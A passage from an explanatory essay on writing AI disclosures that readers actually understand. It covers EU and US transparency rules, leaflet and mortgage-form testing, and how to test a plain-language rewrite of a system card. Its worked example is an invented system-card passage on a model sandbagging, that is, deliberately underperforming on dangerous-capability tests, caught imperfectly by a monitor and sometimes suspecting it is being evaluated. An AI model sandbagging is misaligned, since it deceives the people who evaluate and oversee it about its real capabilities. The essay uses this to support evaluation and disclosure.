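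Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and public services, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A benefits office that already has a system may have longer, because the Act exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly, and gives suppliers and public authorities until August 2, 2030 to make systems intended for public authorities comply.

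The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies used to have to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. Under the new text, they have to support its development but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", so they are not required to test their staff.

Technical standards could still define what "comprehensible" means in practice. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Most of the others are unfinished, so they could still include a way to test instructions on readers.

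### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus postponed the section that defines high-risk systems but not this right, which took effect in August 2026 with most of the Act. A benefits claimant therefore seems to have a right to explanations of decisions based on high-risk systems, even though the definition of those systems doesn't apply until December 2027. A court may eventually have to decide what effect the right has before that date.

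BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. That would be stricter than requiring clear wording, because a claimant can understand every sentence of a refusal and still not know what to dispute.

The EU's top court, the CJEU, has already adopted something like this standard under data protection law. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). According to a passage quoted by the data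 protection blog datenschutz-notizen, the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a form that is "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible".

The court added that disclosing a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one about Dana's loans. It would help the customer contest the decision or improve an application, but Xuan and colleagues found that people tend to mistake the inputs in a counterfactual for the most important ones. A company could therefore follow the court's suggestion and still leave many customers with a false belief about why it refused them.

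### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish realistic AI-made fakes of people or events must label them. The article doesn't require chatbots to carry a warning that they make mistakes, so it doesn't cover the small-print warning under an answer about a medicine's dose.

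The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July treat a notice as clear if people can notice it, understand it easily and access it, including people with disabilities. A notice fails if people can easily miss it, for instance because it is only in a manual or in terms of use "that are often not read by users". This is sensible given the evidence that few people open such documents. But the guidelines' section on clear notices doesn't require companies to test whether readers understand their notices.

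The law relies partly on a hypothetical person. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a developer deciding whether it is obvious that a chatbot is an AI has to consider an average person who is "reasonably well-informed, circumspect, and observant". Lawyers can argue about what this person would notice without asking anyone, but a developer could get a better answer by asking a hundred real people, which could be done in an afternoon.

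Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, but FPF reported that several EU countries had not yet appointed one for certain systems.

### American rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the law most relevant to system cards. Since January 2026, large developers of the most advanced models have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessments of those risks. They must publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, a requirement about making it easy to find. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

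SB 53 doesn't seem to prohibit sentences that are true and easy to find but incomprehensible. A lawyer might argue that a sentence is misleading if most of its readers misunderstand it. A comprehension test would be useful evidence in such a case, though the developer could reply that it wrote the report for specialists.

Several states regulate wording more directly. Starting in January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses that use automated technology for certain significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, to give people a plain-language explanation of its purpose beforehand. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, whose start date lawmakers later postponed, also called for plain-language notices.

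When officials need a rule they can check, they may choose one that doesn't test whether readers understand the text, as older state laws show. Connecticut's plain-language law for consumer contracts offers businesses numerical limits, including an average of fewer than 22 words per sentence and fewer than 1.55 syllables per word. A business can check its contract against them in seconds. But "The model can sandbag its evals" is within both limits, and many non-experts wouldn't know it means that the model can deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities.

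### Twenty patients and a leaflet

EU medicines law requires the leaflet in a medicine box to reflect consultation with the patients it is meant for, and drug companies usually meet this requirement with a user test. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one. The company first tries its questions on a few people. An interviewer then gives the leaflet to ten people and asks them to find particular items and explain each one in their own words. The company revises anything that caused trouble and tests the leaflet on another ten people.

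The target is for 90% of participants to find an item and for 90% of those to show that they understand it. That is 81% of all participants, which the guideline rounds to 16 out of 20 for each question. The test measures separately whether people can find the information and whether they understand it, not whether they liked the leaflet.

But twenty people are too few to establish how well patients in general understand an item. If 16 out of 20 answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to 94%. An item that only 70% of patients could find and understand would have a 24% chance of passing. A leaflet can also fail even if 90% of patients can find and understand each of its twelve items. Each item would have a 96% chance of passing, but the chance of all twelve passing would be only about 59%, if the results are independent.

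The test is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If 30% of patients misread a sentence, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) that at least one of the first ten participants will misread it. The interviewer can then ask anyone who does what they thought it meant. A developer could test the executive summary of a system card this way in a week.

The result also depends on what the interviewer asks. The patients taking statins greatly overestimated the likelihood of a "rare" side effect, but they could still have answered correctly if asked whether it was common or rare. A user test of the phrase "low risk" would therefore need to ask readers how likely they think the harm is.

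### Mortgage forms

User tests have no control group, so they can't show whether a new text is better than the old one. US agencies compared versions of mortgage forms to find out. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), Lacko and Pappalardo of the Federal Trade Commission gave 819 mortgage customers either the forms then required by law or a prototype. People given the required forms answered 61% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for those given the prototype. About half of those given the required forms couldn't identify the loan amount, and nearly nine in ten couldn't identify the total up-front charges.

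The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later combined several overlapping forms into two new ones. It commissioned the Kleimann Communication Group to test them on 858 people, who answered 29% more questions correctly with the new forms than with the old. That is a relative increase, so the gain in percentage points was smaller. The agencies had changed the layout and content as well as the wording, and their tests can't separate the effects of these changes, though that hardly matters to a regulator choosing a form.

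An earlier experiment by Lacko and Pappalardo is perhaps the best argument for testing a disclosure before making it compulsory. Regulators had proposed that mortgage brokers tell customers how much the lender was paying the broker. When the broker's loan was the cheaper of two, about nine in ten people who didn't see this disclosure could tell it was cheaper, compared with roughly two thirds of those who did. Although every figure on the form was correct, many people apparently counted the payment as an extra cost when it was already reflected in the loan's price.

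A system card could mislead readers in the same way. If one developer reports that its model suspected it was being tested in 31% of records, and a competitor doesn't check for this, an aide might conclude that the competitor's model is safer.

### A passage and a decision

Suppose a legislator's aide has to advise whether a member should press a developer for outside testing. The developer's system card contains this invented passage:

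> We checked 2,400 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found none. Our monitor caught 70% of synthetic sandbagging examples. In 31% of transcripts, the model said that it was, or might be, under evaluation. Fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint to draw out its full capabilities did not improve its performance on biology or cyber tasks, but we did not repeat this on the released model. We think sandbagging is unlikely to have materially affected our capability results.

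Starting from the decision makes clear what the plain version has to keep. The case for outside testing depends mostly on the limitations, such as the monitor's failure to catch 30% of planted examples, and much less on the exact number of records.

### Drafting with AI, and what can go wrong

Many developers would presumably ask a language model for the first draft. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), give a reason to check it closely. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. For three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, 26% to 73% of the summaries contained broader conclusions than the original. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by people.

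The changes were often small. A model might turn a past-tense finding about the people in a study into a present-tense statement about people in general. Overgeneralisation became more common when the researchers told the models to avoid inaccuracies, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models are now out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the results are a reason not to assume that each new model will overgeneralise less.

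A larger study later in 2025, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, found other kinds of error. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details, in 20%. The assistants had to find their own sources, which is harder than rewriting a paragraph, so the figures are more relevant to an aide who asks a chatbot what a system card says than to a developer who pastes in a passage to be rewritten.

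An AI draft of the sandbagging passage might read like this, which is also invented:

> The model does not hide its abilities. Automated checks of 2,400 safety tests found no sandbagging, even though the model sometimes knew it was being tested. Extra training did not make it more dangerous. Sandbagging did not affect our results.

It is short and confident, and most readers would probably prefer it to the original.

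### Checking the draft claim by claim

The next step is to split the original into single claims and look for each one in the draft. Google's researchers had a language model do this, but a specialist can do it by hand for one important page.

| Claim in the original | First draft | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor identified no sandbagging in 2,400 records | "The model does not hide its abilities", then the finding | A finding about some records becomes a fact about the model |
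| The monitor caught 70% of planted examples | Missing | Readers don't learn that the monitor misses cases |
| In 31% of records, the model wrote that it might be in a test | "sometimes knew it was being tested" | The figure is missing, and a suspicion becomes knowledge |
| Extra training of an earlier version did not raise its biology or hacking scores | "did not make it more dangerous" | The version and the subjects are missing |
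| The developer did not repeat this on the released model | Missing | Readers will assume the result applies to the released model |
| Sandbagging is unlikely to have changed the results much | "did not affect our results" | A judgement becomes a certainty |

The draft fails on all six claims. Its first sentence is the kind of generalisation that Peters and Chin-Yee found, and is probably the one a journalist would quote.

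The specialist then has to check in the other direction, by tracing every claim in the draft back to the original. This catches additions, which are easy to miss when the checker is only looking for omissions. A corrected version might read:

> A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If our model did this, it would look less dangerous than it is. Our software checked the records of 2,400 tests of dangerous abilities and found no sandbagging, but it can miss cases. It caught 70% of the examples we planted. In 31% of the records, the model wrote that it might be in a test. We also gave an earlier version of the model extra training to bring out any hidden skill in biology and hacking, and its scores did not rise. We did not repeat this with the version we released. We think sandbagging probably made little difference to our test results.

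This is almost twice as long as the original because it replaces "recall", "elicitation" and "checkpoint" with explanations. The first two sentences are new, so the developer's specialists need to approve them. "Unlikely" is still just as vague, and an editor can't fix that without asking the developer what probability it meant.

### Eight questions

Someone who has seen only the original should write the questions, as in the Google trial. Each of the eight questions has four options, including "The passage does not say", so guessing would get two right on average.

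| | Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many test records did the software check? | 2,400 | Finding a fact |
| 2 | What would a sandbagging model be doing? | Scoring low on purpose | Understanding |
| 3 | What does the 31% describe? | How often the model wrote that it might be in a test | Understanding |
| 4 | What did the developer conclude about its test results? | Sandbagging probably didn't change them much | Understanding |
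| 5 | How did the software do on planted examples? | It missed about three in ten | A caveat the first draft omitted |
| 6 | Which version of the model got the extra training? | Only an earlier one | A caveat the first draft omitted |
| 7 | A model fails a hacking task because it misreads the instructions. Is it sandbagging? | No, because it didn't fail on purpose | A new case |
| 8 | An outside tester finds one case of sandbagging in the same 2,400 records. Does this prove that the passage was false? | No, because the software can miss cases | A new case |

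Without questions 5 and 6, even the first draft might do quite well.

Question 8 is the hardest and the most useful for the aide. If the software misses 30% of cases and real sandbagging is as easy to spot as the planted examples, the software has a 30% chance of missing a single case but only a 2.7% chance (0.3^3) of missing all three if there are three. An aide who understands the passage would see that the result makes widespread sandbagging unlikely but can't rule out a few cases.

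Before the main test, an interviewer should try the questions on ten or twenty people, as is done for medicine leaflets. Some questions will turn out to be ambiguous, and some wrong options will be so implausible that nobody chooses them.

The test also needs to measure the decision, which has no single right answer. Each reader could write one question for the member to ask the developer. Two specialists who don't know which version the reader saw would then judge whether the question addresses a real gap in the evidence. "Will you repeat the extra training on the released model?" would score well, but "Is your model safe?" would not.

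### How many readers?

A computer assigns each reader at random to the original or the plain version. Readers keep the passage in view, as an aide would. The number of readers needed depends on how much scores vary between readers and on the smallest gain worth detecting.

The Behavioural Insights Team's room-sharing trial also used eight multiple-choice questions. Its standard error implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9 questions. The Google trial is a reasonable guide to the likely gain, since its simplified texts raised scores by about four percentage points, or 0.32 of a question on an eight-question test.

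The usual formula for the number of readers in each arm is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation and *d* is the gain. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that if the two versions were equally good, the test would report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the plain version really were better by *d*, the test would detect this four times in five. With the figures above,

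*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 3.61 / 0.1024 ≈ 553

The developer therefore needs about 550 readers per arm, or 1,100 in all. The number is very sensitive to the gain:

| True gain | Out of eight questions | Readers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.16 | 2,200 |
| 4 points | 0.32 | 550 |
| 10 points | 0.8 | 90 |
| 20 points | 1.6 | 22 |

The sandbagging passage is full of unfamiliar terms, so the gain could well be closer to the 14.6 points that Google found for biomedical texts. A hundred readers per arm would be enough to detect a gain that large. But if a developer tested a hundred per arm and found no gain, it couldn't conclude that the rewrite had failed, because a test of that size would usually miss a four-point gain.

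Few legislatures could supply 1,100 aides, so the developer could instead recruit adults online who have no training in machine learning, pay them a bonus for right answers, and interview a few dozen real aides to check that they have trouble with the same things. At $5 a reader, the main test would cost $5,500, which is very little for a company that trains such models. Testing all 200 pages of a card this way would cost over a million dollars, so it makes sense to start with the summary and the passages relevant to a decision.

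### Comparing scores with confidence

After each question, readers also state how likely they think it is that their answer is right, from 25% for a pure guess to 100%. If they judge their own understanding well, their average confidence should be close to the share of questions they get right. Suppose the developer tests two plain versions, with another 550 readers for the second, and gets these invented results:

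| Version | Right answers | Average confidence | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Plain version A | 55% | 62% | 7 points |
| Plain version B | 46% | 76% | 30 points |

People surveyed would probably rate Version B the clearest text. But its readers understand hardly any more than readers of the original and are much more confident, so for an aide it could be worse than the original.

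Version A looks better on both measures, but the developer should check the two questions on caveats (5 and 6) before publishing it, because a ten-point gain overall could hide a loss on one of them. With 550 readers per arm, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about eight points on a single question, and it would often miss smaller losses. The developer should therefore decide before collecting any data how large a loss on either question would require returning the draft to the editor, and publish that threshold with the results.
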